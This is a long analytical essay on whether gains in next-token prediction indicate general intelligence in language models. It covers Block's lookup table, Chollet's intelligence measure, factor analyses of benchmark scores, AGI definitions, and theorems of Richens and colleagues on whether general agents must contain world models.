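In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that even flawless conversation would not prove intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of a certain length and store them all in a machine. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block thought that it had the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

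The table is far too large to exist. If a conversation has 100 words and each word has ten sensible options, the table needs 10^100 entries, while the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. Block's argument doesn't depend on building the machine, because he claimed only that the definition of intelligence requires more than intelligent behaviour. But a real system can't contain the full table, so a model with a trillion parameters has to compute most of its replies by some more compact method.

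That method need not be a model of the world. In the multiplication example, a program could work out the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers, estimate the product's length from their lengths, and store the answers for round numbers. These shortcuts take much less space than a table of all products and get many digits right, but they will fail on most long multiplications.

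Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suspects that language models may work in this way. The first of her two essays, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, collects informal definitions of a world model as something that captures causes, leaves out detail and takes little work to use. In the second, *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM* (2025), she concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for such models in large language models. She accepted that there was some evidence for them in networks trained on narrow domains such as Othello, chess and mazes, but also saw evidence that large "bags of heuristics" explain what these networks can do.

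Of these versions, Mitchell's most strongly supports the simulator reading, because it concerns ability and not only goals. A heuristic is reliable in the cases that shaped it, so a system made of heuristics could keep improving at prediction by adding more of them and still fail on new cases that none of them cover. Her conclusion dates from February 2025 and depends on experiments, so newer experiments could overturn it.

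### Can a predictor surpass the authors of its text?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, rejected a popular form of the simulator reading, which holds that a model trained on human text can at best equal the people who wrote it. He argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The writer picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them to get 8,633. A model that has read only "8,633" has to find the factors, which is harder, and becomes practically impossible for ordinary computers when the primes are hundreds of digits long. Similarly, scientists run an experiment and write down the result, but a model reading their paper has to predict the result from the description of the method. Yudkowsky concluded that systems like GPT are predictors, not imitators, and that their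 task does not limit them to human-level ability.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that imitating human text doesn't cap a model at human ability, but he disputed the reasoning. He argued that we can infer little about what a limited system will learn from what its task would reward. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, for example, but they never learn to. He also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that GPT's task is harder than being a human. Brains predict signals from the senses, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly, since both depend on everything that happens in the world. In practice, both brains and language models have to ration their computation. An efficient predictor would treat a list of random-looking numbers as random and use its computation elsewhere. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the idea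 that imitation limits a model to the abilities of the people who wrote its training text.

They agree on that narrower point, and the popular version of the simulator view is wrong. But Kulveit is right that the absence of a ceiling doesn't show how capable a particular model will become. It also doesn't show that the model's abilities will be broad, since a predictor could surpass every human expert at forecasting one kind of data and gain no other ability.

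### Weather models

One actual case is GenCast, a weather forecasting model that Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2024. It learned from reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2018. It takes two recent states of the atmosphere, twelve hours apart, and generates a possible state twelve hours after the later one. Thirty such steps make a fifteen-day forecast, and repeated runs give a range of possible futures with their probabilities.

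DeepMind compared its weather model GenCast with ENS, the forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on the weather of 2019. ENS solves physical equations for the movement of air and heat, whereas GenCast learned from examples how the atmosphere changes. GenCast was more accurate than ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length.

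Nobody took GenCast's accuracy as a sign of general intelligence. The model accepts only a grid of quantities such as temperature, wind and pressure, and it returns another such grid. It has no input for an action or a goal, so it can't decide whether to close an airport. Raising its score from 97.2% to 100% would not change this. A large gain in predictive accuracy, even one that beats the best alternative, is therefore not enough to infer general intelligence.

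Defenders of language models can answer that GenCast is narrow because weather data are narrow, whereas a model trained on text has to predict writing about medicine, law, engineering and gossip. This difference is real, and it explains why people suspect general intelligence in a chatbot but not in a weather model. An advocate of the simulator reading can reply that broad data produce a broad simulator. GenCast handles both monsoons and blizzards because its training included both. If a language model handles both medicine and law for the same reason, its breadth is little evidence of how well it would handle something its training did not include.

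### The cerebellum

The human brain contains a specialised predictor. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, holds about 80% of the brain's neurons. According to a leading theory, it receives a copy of each command to the muscles and predicts what the body will feel. The brain needs such predictions because signals from a moving hand arrive late, and a person who guided the hand by those signals would keep missing the target.

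Chris Miall and colleagues tested this in 2007. They asked people to move an arm slowly to one side and then reach quickly for a target. Just before the reach, they disrupted the cerebellum with a magnetic pulse. The errors were what one would expect if the brain had planned the reach from where the hand had been about 140 milliseconds earlier. So the cerebellum's predictor, unlike GenCast, takes actions into account, as a world model for planning must.

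Damage to the cerebellum makes movements clumsy but usually leaves much of a person's reasoning intact, which suggests that the kind of prediction the cerebellum does well is only one component of general intelligence. But the damage can also impair language and planning, so the cerebellum probably contributes to thought as well as movement.

In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) describe biological intelligence as accurate prediction, by which they mean prediction that helps an organism control its situation under uncertainty and save energy. Accuracy in their sense includes transfer, in which the organism adapts general knowledge to a new situation by acting there. They think large language models are impressive at abstract prediction but weak at this kind of transfer. By their standard, a lower prediction error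 on familiar data would be little evidence of intelligence unless the system could also use its predictions in new surroundings.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a powerful predictor that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call the design "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. In their account, agency depends on goal-directedness and the range of actions open to a system as well as on intelligence. A person with complete paralysis, for example, may be very intelligent and yet unable to act on the world.

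*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could achieve this. The proposed system would record most text as claims, such as "a writer said that the capital is Sydney", and treat the truth of each claim as a separate question. In the earlier example, it could learn that 30% of writers say Sydney and still give Canberra a probability close to 1. Training would use a fixed dataset and would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

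The paper also derives a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they have not measured them for a working system. They also specify what converting text into claims must achieve, but do not give a finished algorithm for it. The proposal is a reason to think that a system can predict well without being an agent, but it has not yet been demonstrated.

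Even if Scientist AI works, planning would be easy to add. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could ask the system how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. If the predictor could answer such questions well in every field, a short program that kept asking them would turn it into a general planner. It would then be odd to call the predictor "only a simulator", since it would do nearly all the difficult parts of the planning. Bengio and colleagues describe Scientist AI as intelligent, and argue against giving such a system goals.

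### Models trained by reinforcement

The simulator argument assumes that training rewards a model for matching its data. AI companies now add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer or for results that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests. In the geography example, if Canberra earns a reward of 1 and Sydney earns 0, a model that answers Canberra with probability q earns an average reward of q. The best value of q is then 1 instead of 0.7, so this training moves the model away from the distribution of its text.

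Writers disagree about how far the simulator view holds. Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, argues that a model tuned on human feedback is still a simulator, but one that consistently plays a single character, a helpful and honest assistant. Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to models without such tuning, and thought the distinction between simulator and character might begin to break down after it. Bengio and colleagues go further and think a model may pick up human drives from text alone, and that rewarding its answers for their effect on human raters makes this worse.

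A model's outputs can affect later training even without reinforcement learning. In an example from *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a model finds a very good way to explain a formula, users repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. This reinforces the computation that produced the explanation, because it changed what people write. So janus's point that predictions never alter the training text holds within a single training run, but not from one generation of models to the next.

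Whether simulation explains a given skill depends on what reinforcement learning changed. If a model already solved a type of problem in one attempt out of a hundred, and reinforcement raises this to ninety, Alexander's description fits fairly well, because reinforcement has mostly made the model play its most competent character. If the original model almost never found a solution, whatever the prompt, then reinforcement has built most of the skill, and saying that the model simulates somebody in its training text explains little.

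An agent with goals can still be as narrow as Deep Blue. janus's example of an agent is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned to win through reinforcement learning. Rewarding a language model for solving programming problems may likewise make it more of an agent without extending its abilities beyond programming. Because the model trained on the rewarded tasks, success on them could reflect either general intelligence or only a stronger simulator.

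## The case for judging by learning speed or by breadth instead

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task known in advance, however great, does not show intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns its initial knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Other researchers judge by breadth, and treat generality as a matter of degree or as a profile of abilities. On both views, a fall in prediction error is at most indirect evidence of general intelligence.

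### Skill without intelligence

Chollet's simplest example is a program that stores situations from a video game with a good move for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the move stored with it. With enough recorded play, it can reach any level of skill. But it fails in situations unlike any it has stored, and more recordings of the same game won't help it with a different game.

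Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because a strong player must have learned the game with an ability they could have used to learn many other things. The inference fails for Deep Blue because its engineers supplied what a human player has to learn.

Chollet therefore separates the *intelligent system*, which learns, from the *skill program* it produces. For example, an algorithm that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a network it has trained to play one game is a skill program. He thinks the skill program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a mathematical proof.

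### Chollet's formula

Without most of its notation, Chollet's formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × average over training runs of (generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

- **Value** is the weight that the tester gives to a task. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence would give weight only to tasks that matter to people.
- **Skill** is the level of performance at which the tester counts the task as solved. A training run that doesn't reach this level contributes zero to the average.
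- **Priors** are what the system knows about the task before training. Chollet takes the shortest program that solves the task and asks what share of it the system already contains.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that training offers, as a share of the length of the same program. An example that repeats what the system has already absorbed counts as zero. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again each time it returns.
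- **Generalization difficulty** is how far the test differs from the training. Take the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, together with everything the system contained at the start. The difficulty is the share of the test solution that these two do not supply, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the shortest program for forecasting river floods to a required accuracy is 1,000 bits long, and two systems, Quick and Slow, both reach this accuracy. Each starts with 100 of those bits, so each has priors of 0.1. Quick gets the other 900 bits from a hundred examples, at nine bits each, so its experience is 0.9. Slow needs a million examples. It has to see each piece of information eleven times before learning it, so its experience is 9.9. The rest of its examples only repeat what it already knows.

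If the generalization difficulty is 0.4 for both, value and skill are 1, and every training run succeeds, Quick scores 0.4 ÷ 1 = 0.4 and Slow scores 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.04. Their forecasts are equally good, but by this measure Quick is ten times as intelligent on this task. The ratio would be ten thousand if the formula counted examples, but it counts useful information.

The engineers of a third system, Prepared, built in 900 of the 1,000 bits. Prepared also needs only a hundred examples, but it had most of the test solution from the start, so the generalization difficulty falls too, say to 0.04.

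| System | Examples | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Slow | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Prepared | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Prepared learns from as few examples as Quick but scores no better than Slow. If the floods in the test follow exactly the same pattern as those in training, the shortest program that fits the training data also works on the test, so the generalization difficulty is zero and all three systems score zero. By this definition, more accurate forecasting under familiar conditions is not evidence of intelligence, however quickly the system learned to do it.

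The definition also conflicts with the idea that a good predictor should prefer the simplest rule that fits. Chollet imagines a learner that sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). One of the shortest rules that fit is "true above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. This example proves little, because −0.1 could just as well have been "false", and then the short rule would have been right. Solomonoff's predictor also keeps every program that fits the data, not only the shortest. Chollet's broader point is more convincing. A learner that discards everything its past tasks didn't require may lack something that a future task needs.

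### Can anyone measure priors and experience?

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real language model because, like Legg and Hutter's score, they depend on shortest programs. Even a rough estimate would require deciding how much of the internet bears on flood forecasting. It is also unclear whether the training text counts as experience or as priors. It is experience if the intelligent system is the training algorithm, but part of the priors if the system is the finished model, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical.

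Chollet proposes controlling for priors and experience without measuring them. The tester chooses tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, gives every test-taker the same few examples, and lists the knowledge that the tasks presuppose. Chollet built such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three attempts to draw the second one exactly. The tasks presuppose only knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that Chollet considers close to innate in people. He kept 200 of the 600 evaluation tasks private.

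New tasks are a good but incomplete control. Keeping them secret stops a system from storing the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. Two models with the same score may also have needed very different amounts of training, which the score does not show.

Anyone comparing two systems by Chollet's definition needs to know what each started with. But success on new tasks is more direct evidence of whether a model's ability extends beyond its training, and the amount of training is secondary. A model that learned slowly from an enormous amount of text and then coped with unfamiliar rules would support the general-intelligence reading, even if it scored poorly on Chollet's formula. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning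 is a manifestation of it. Chollet himself did not claim that his definition was the only correct one.

### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

Chollet also denies that general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks. He compares it to physical fitness: people who run well tend to swim and throw well too, so a researcher could calculate a general fitness factor, but even a very fit person could not survive on Venus. Chollet thinks human minds are specialised in the same way. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

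LeCun concludes from such limits that the concept of general intelligence is "complete BS", as he put it in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, a December 2025 podcast episode. People think of themselves as general, he said, "but it's simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

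Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" and described brains as "extremely general". Hassabis granted that any finite system needs some specialisation, but argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that brains and AI foundation models approximate such a system. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

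The specialisation that Hassabis granted follows from the *no-free-lunch theorem*. As Chollet explains it, any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across every possible problem. For example, there are sixteen sequences of four binary digits. A predictor that sees the first three digits and expects the third to repeat is right about the fourth in eight of the sixteen. Every other rule also gets eight, because each opening of three digits has two continuations and the rule predicts only one of them. A method can do better than chance only if some sequences are more likely than others and the method favours the likely ones.

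If universal intelligence means beating other methods on every possible problem, the theorem rules it out for both people and machines. But Hassabis had already distinguished general intelligence from universal intelligence. The theorem also gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those in which the past doesn't help predict the future. Chollet points out that the problems that matter in our universe, with its particular laws, are not distributed that way. The theorem does not determine how many of those problems one mind or model can handle.

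Hassabis's argument from computability doesn't settle the question either. An ordinary laptop could also run any program, given enough time and memory. But finding the right program from limited experience is hard, and a system that can run that program may not be able to find it.

LeCun and Hassabis both accept that human minds are limited. They disagree mostly about whether to call a wide but limited range "general". Chollet proposes stating the range of tasks first and then asking how well a system learns within it, which replaces the dispute over the word with a question that tests can address.

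### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Researchers use *factor analysis* to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for such correlations, and to calculate how much of the variance in scores each one explains. In people, the largest factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

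The pattern is even stronger in language models. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests, and one factor explained about 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, though it found up to three factors stronger than random data would produce. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

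The number of factors depends on the models, the tests and the method. A statistical check on raw scores in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggested five. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which together explained 82% of the variance. Tests of next-token prediction belonged mainly to the language-modelling factor, so skill at predicting text was partly separate from skill at reasoning in those models. This may not hold for later models.

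Test scores can have a strong common factor without a common ability behind them. For example, three models that are only lookup tables might store the answers to 20%, 50% and 80% of the questions in each of five exams. Their scores would rise together on all five, so one factor would explain all the variance, but none of the models could answer a question that isn't in its table.

Krakauer describes several ways something similar could happen with real models. They train on overlapping text from the internet, later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything, and laboratories optimise their models for known benchmarks. To remove the effect of time, he subtracted the score expected for each model's release date. The common factor still explained 77% of the variance, so general progress over time accounts for only part of the factor. But models from the same period still differ in size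 and training data, and these differences could also raise or lower many scores together. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and expertise.

Some evidence also suggests that models have begun to specialise. Krakauer's common factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models with long chains of reasoning arrived. The second figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer says he cannot confirm the change statistically.

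A common factor, whatever its cause, describes differences between models rather than what any one of them can do. Weak models can show the same pattern as strong ones. So although the high percentages are good evidence that benchmark scores tend to rise together, they give little evidence that a model that has improved on those benchmarks will handle something new.

### Profiles of ability

Another approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test each one. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of factor analyses of human test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total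 of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

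The scoring table has no separate row for prediction. Planning is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, along with deduction, induction, understanding what others think, and inferring an unstated rule from feedback. On-the-spot reasoning is worth ten points in total, so perfect planning would add only a fraction of that.

Critics object to how Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points. A system with half marks for every ability gets 50, and so does a system with full marks for five abilities and none for the rest. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that this kind of average lets exceptional performance in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions can be generally intelligent. Such a system loses only ten points for this. The failure would matter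 much more for the robot on the polished floor, which would have to rediscover every day that the floor is slippery.

The choice of abilities also affects the result. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score in which sensory and motor ability counts for half. A chatbot with full marks for every cognitive ability and none for movement would get 50% on this scale.

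Neither choice of weights addresses the possibility that the model is only a stronger simulator. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that breadth in a profile like this means coverage of many domains, and does not require success under new conditions. A model could gain points in mathematics, writing and speech by training on each of them, and the result would be a broad simulator. Hendrycks and colleagues define on-the-spot reasoning as solving novel problems that learned habits alone cannot solve, so its rise from 0 to 7 is better evidence of general intelligence than the overall rise from 27 to 57. But the rise in on-the-spot reasoning supports the general-intelligence reading only if the test problems were new to the model.

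### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California, San Diego concluded in *Nature* that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They assume that people have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees, and they set aside the view that nobody has it. They also criticise sceptics who respond to every new success by predicting failure just beyond it, which they call dogma instead of science.

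The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that much of the case rests on benchmarks, which test specific capabilities under controlled conditions, and that doing well on them does not entail general intelligence. Marcus is one of the many co-authors of the Hendrycks definition, by which GPT-5 was little more than halfway to AGI. His objection is sound, but a sceptic who relies on it should also say which tests would count. Otherwise the complaint from Chen and colleagues about retreating hypotheses is fair.

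Another, less convincing objection is that people's behaviour has to serve as evidence because nobody fully understands how human minds work, whereas engineers built language models to predict tokens and know how that works. As Kulveit argued against Yudkowsky, we can infer little about what a system will learn from the task it trains on, so knowing the objective doesn't replace testing the result.

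A person can defend the concept of general intelligence without claiming that it has arrived. In January 2026, a few weeks after his exchange with LeCun, Hassabis said in Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). At Google I/O later that year, he said that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The Decoder reports that he thought AGI possible within five years.

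## Whether general ability requires a world model, and whether a world model is enough

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent does not need a world model to succeed at many different goals. He proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from a loop of sensing and acting without any internal representation. If he was right, a system could become general without becoming a better simulator.

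### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem seems to contradict him. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, a title that became a slogan. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep it steady, such as a thermostat. The slogan suggests that a good thermostat must contain a model of the house.

According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, which always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpreted this policy as a model of the system. But the policy may give the same response to every state. For example, a robot that always moves right will end up in the last room of a row and stay there, so its position becomes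 perfectly predictable. By this standard, the robot is a model of the building, even though it has no estimate of how often its command to move succeeds.

The theorems that decision theorists use to assign beliefs to people have a similar gap. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising expected benefit under some set of probabilities, but those probabilities may be false. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may even be able to assign a world model to an agent that acts at random, which does not show that the agent has learned anything.

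### The theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from what an agent achieves in the real environment. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy.

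A goal can require a particular state or action now, at the next step or at some later time. It can also combine several sub-goals, either in sequence or as alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, finding the engineer may be the better choice.

The agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance on every goal that consists of up to n sub-goals in order, where δ is the maximum failure rate allowed. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent learned or about its internal structure.

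They prove that an observer who knows only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the robot whose command works 80% of the time, the bound takes these values:

| Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error for P = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.06 |
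| 0.9 | 101 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.06 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must still have an accurate model if it does so for long enough sequences of sub-goals. Rare events are an exception. When P is 0.01, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the bound is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting stuck as zero and still meet the condition.

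### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose an observer wants to find the robot's 0.8 without looking inside it. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can begin with "move right" and then succeed on at most k of five attempts to move from the first room to the second, or begin with "move left" and then succeed on more than k. The robot returns to the first room between attempts and has no time limit. Its opening command commits it to one of the bets but doesn't affect how often the attempts succeed.

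| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best opening command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.942 | move left |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.737 | move left |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.328 | move right |

As the observer raises k, the best opening command switches at k = 4, which gives an estimate of 4/5, or 0.8. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because it may take the worse bet only if that bet's chance is at least 90% of the better one's, and no pair in the table is that close.

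Five attempts give a rough estimate, because an ideal agent would switch at k = 4 for any true probability between about 0.69 and 0.87. With fifty attempts, it would switch at k = 40 only if the probability were between about 0.79 and 0.81. The opening command counts as one sub-goal, and each attempt adds two more, one for giving the command in the right room and one for the result. Five attempts therefore make a goal of depth 11, and fifty make one of depth 101. The observer recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible result.

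The proof uses only a small set of these either-or goals, so it doesn't require the agent to be good at every possible goal. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that masters certain sets of simple tasks has, in principle, enough knowledge to do any task in the same environment.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then recovered a model from each agent's choices. This is the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the settings:

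| Training steps | Maximum goal depth 10 | Maximum goal depth 50 | Maximum goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every amount of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked. As agents learned to handle deeper goals at the same average failure rate, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the bound would suggest. Deeper goals did little to reduce the error for the least trained agents, presumably because those agents' own estimates were poor.

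Each agent in the experiment planned with transition probabilities it had estimated from its training steps. The results therefore show only that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that already has one. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one, which is the case that matters most for the dispute with Brooks.

### Agents with only immediate goals

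The bound is undefined at n = 1 because it divides by zero, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate theorem about agents whose goals all concern the next step. It shows that such an agent can be optimal for every goal of this kind even if its choices provide no information about the transition probabilities.

Success on a wide variety of one-step tasks does not prove that an agent has a world model. Suppose all of a robot's commands have identical effects, and its goal is to be in the next room one step later. Every command is equally good, so the robot can choose perfectly without knowing whether they work 80% of the time or 10%. With longer goals, it may have to compare the chance of one success with the chance of several failures in a row, and that comparison depends on how often the commands work.

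Both theorems are about agents that pursue goals, so they do not show what a language model must learn in order to predict text.

### A model that the agent may never use

The main limit of Richens and colleagues' theorem, which they acknowledge, is that it proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses this model to plan.

An engineer could write a table for the five-attempt bets that lists "move left" for k from 0 to 3 and "move right" for 4 and 5. An observer could recover the estimate 4/5 from this table, although the robot would only look up answers and never simulate a future. To fill in the table, the engineer needed to know roughly how often the command works, and that information is now in the robot. A table for a very large range of goals would be as impractical as Ned Block's table of conversations, but a more compact method would not have to look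 ahead either. Researchers have to examine a network's internal workings to find out whether it looks ahead.

Brooks could therefore accept the theorem but reply that information an outsider can extract from behaviour is not a representation the agent uses. The theorem still rules out the stronger claim that an agent can be reliable across many long goals without learning how its environment responds.

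"General" in this theorem also means success at many goals in one environment whose rules never change. In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that adapts to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than reaching many goals in a fixed environment. Suppose a lamp lights and a bell rings whenever the robot enters a certain room. The robot can plan for any goal involving the lamp and the bell if it knows how often each combination occurs. It needs to know whether the lamp sets off the bell or the bell sets off the lamp only if somebody removes one of them.

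### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the full state. Both assumptions are unrealistic for many systems, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes them.

If the agent can choose at random, its failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half of the best possible chance, and its choices reveal nothing. For lower failure rates, Cifuentes obtains the bound

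|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N, with L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

where N is the number of attempts. For P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and fifty attempts, the error can be up to 0.10, compared with 0.06 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes finds the weaker guarantee natural, because random methods often solve a problem with less understanding. One standard test for prime numbers, for example, uses random trials and simpler mathematics than the corresponding method without them.

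Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The original goals are enormous when written out in full, because fifty attempts can produce exactly forty successes in over ten billion orders. Cifuentes's goals have only two alternatives, such as "succeed r times in a row" or "fail once". The robot succeeds seven times in a row with probability 0.8⁷ = 0.210 and eight times with probability 0.8⁸ = 0.168, while it fails once with probability 0.2, so an ideal agent prefers the run of successes at r = 7 but not at r = 8. The observer can therefore infer that P is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

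The result about hidden states is less convincing as an account of real agents. Formally, it applies even if the robot's camera shows the same grey image in every room. The robot can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, so the only decision that requires intelligence is which bet to take at the start. Choosing correctly requires knowing the 0.8, which the robot could never have learned from its camera. Cifuentes acknowledges this oddity and explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

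### Models that are accurate only in places

A real agent may be excellent at some things and poor at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that this is unavoidable. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses actions from only the current state and goal, no fixed limit below 1 on its failure rate holds at every depth. Small errors can compound, so an agent with 99% of the best possible chance of reaching each sub-goal has 37% of the best possible chance of reaching a hundred in order, and less than 1% of that chance for five hundred.

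This is consistent with the original theorem, which concerns a failure rate up to a given depth. But it weakens one of its more striking consequences, that an agent with a high failure rate must have an almost perfect model if it keeps that rate at ever greater depths. Imperfect agents of the kind Lu and colleagues describe cannot keep that rate at ever greater depths.

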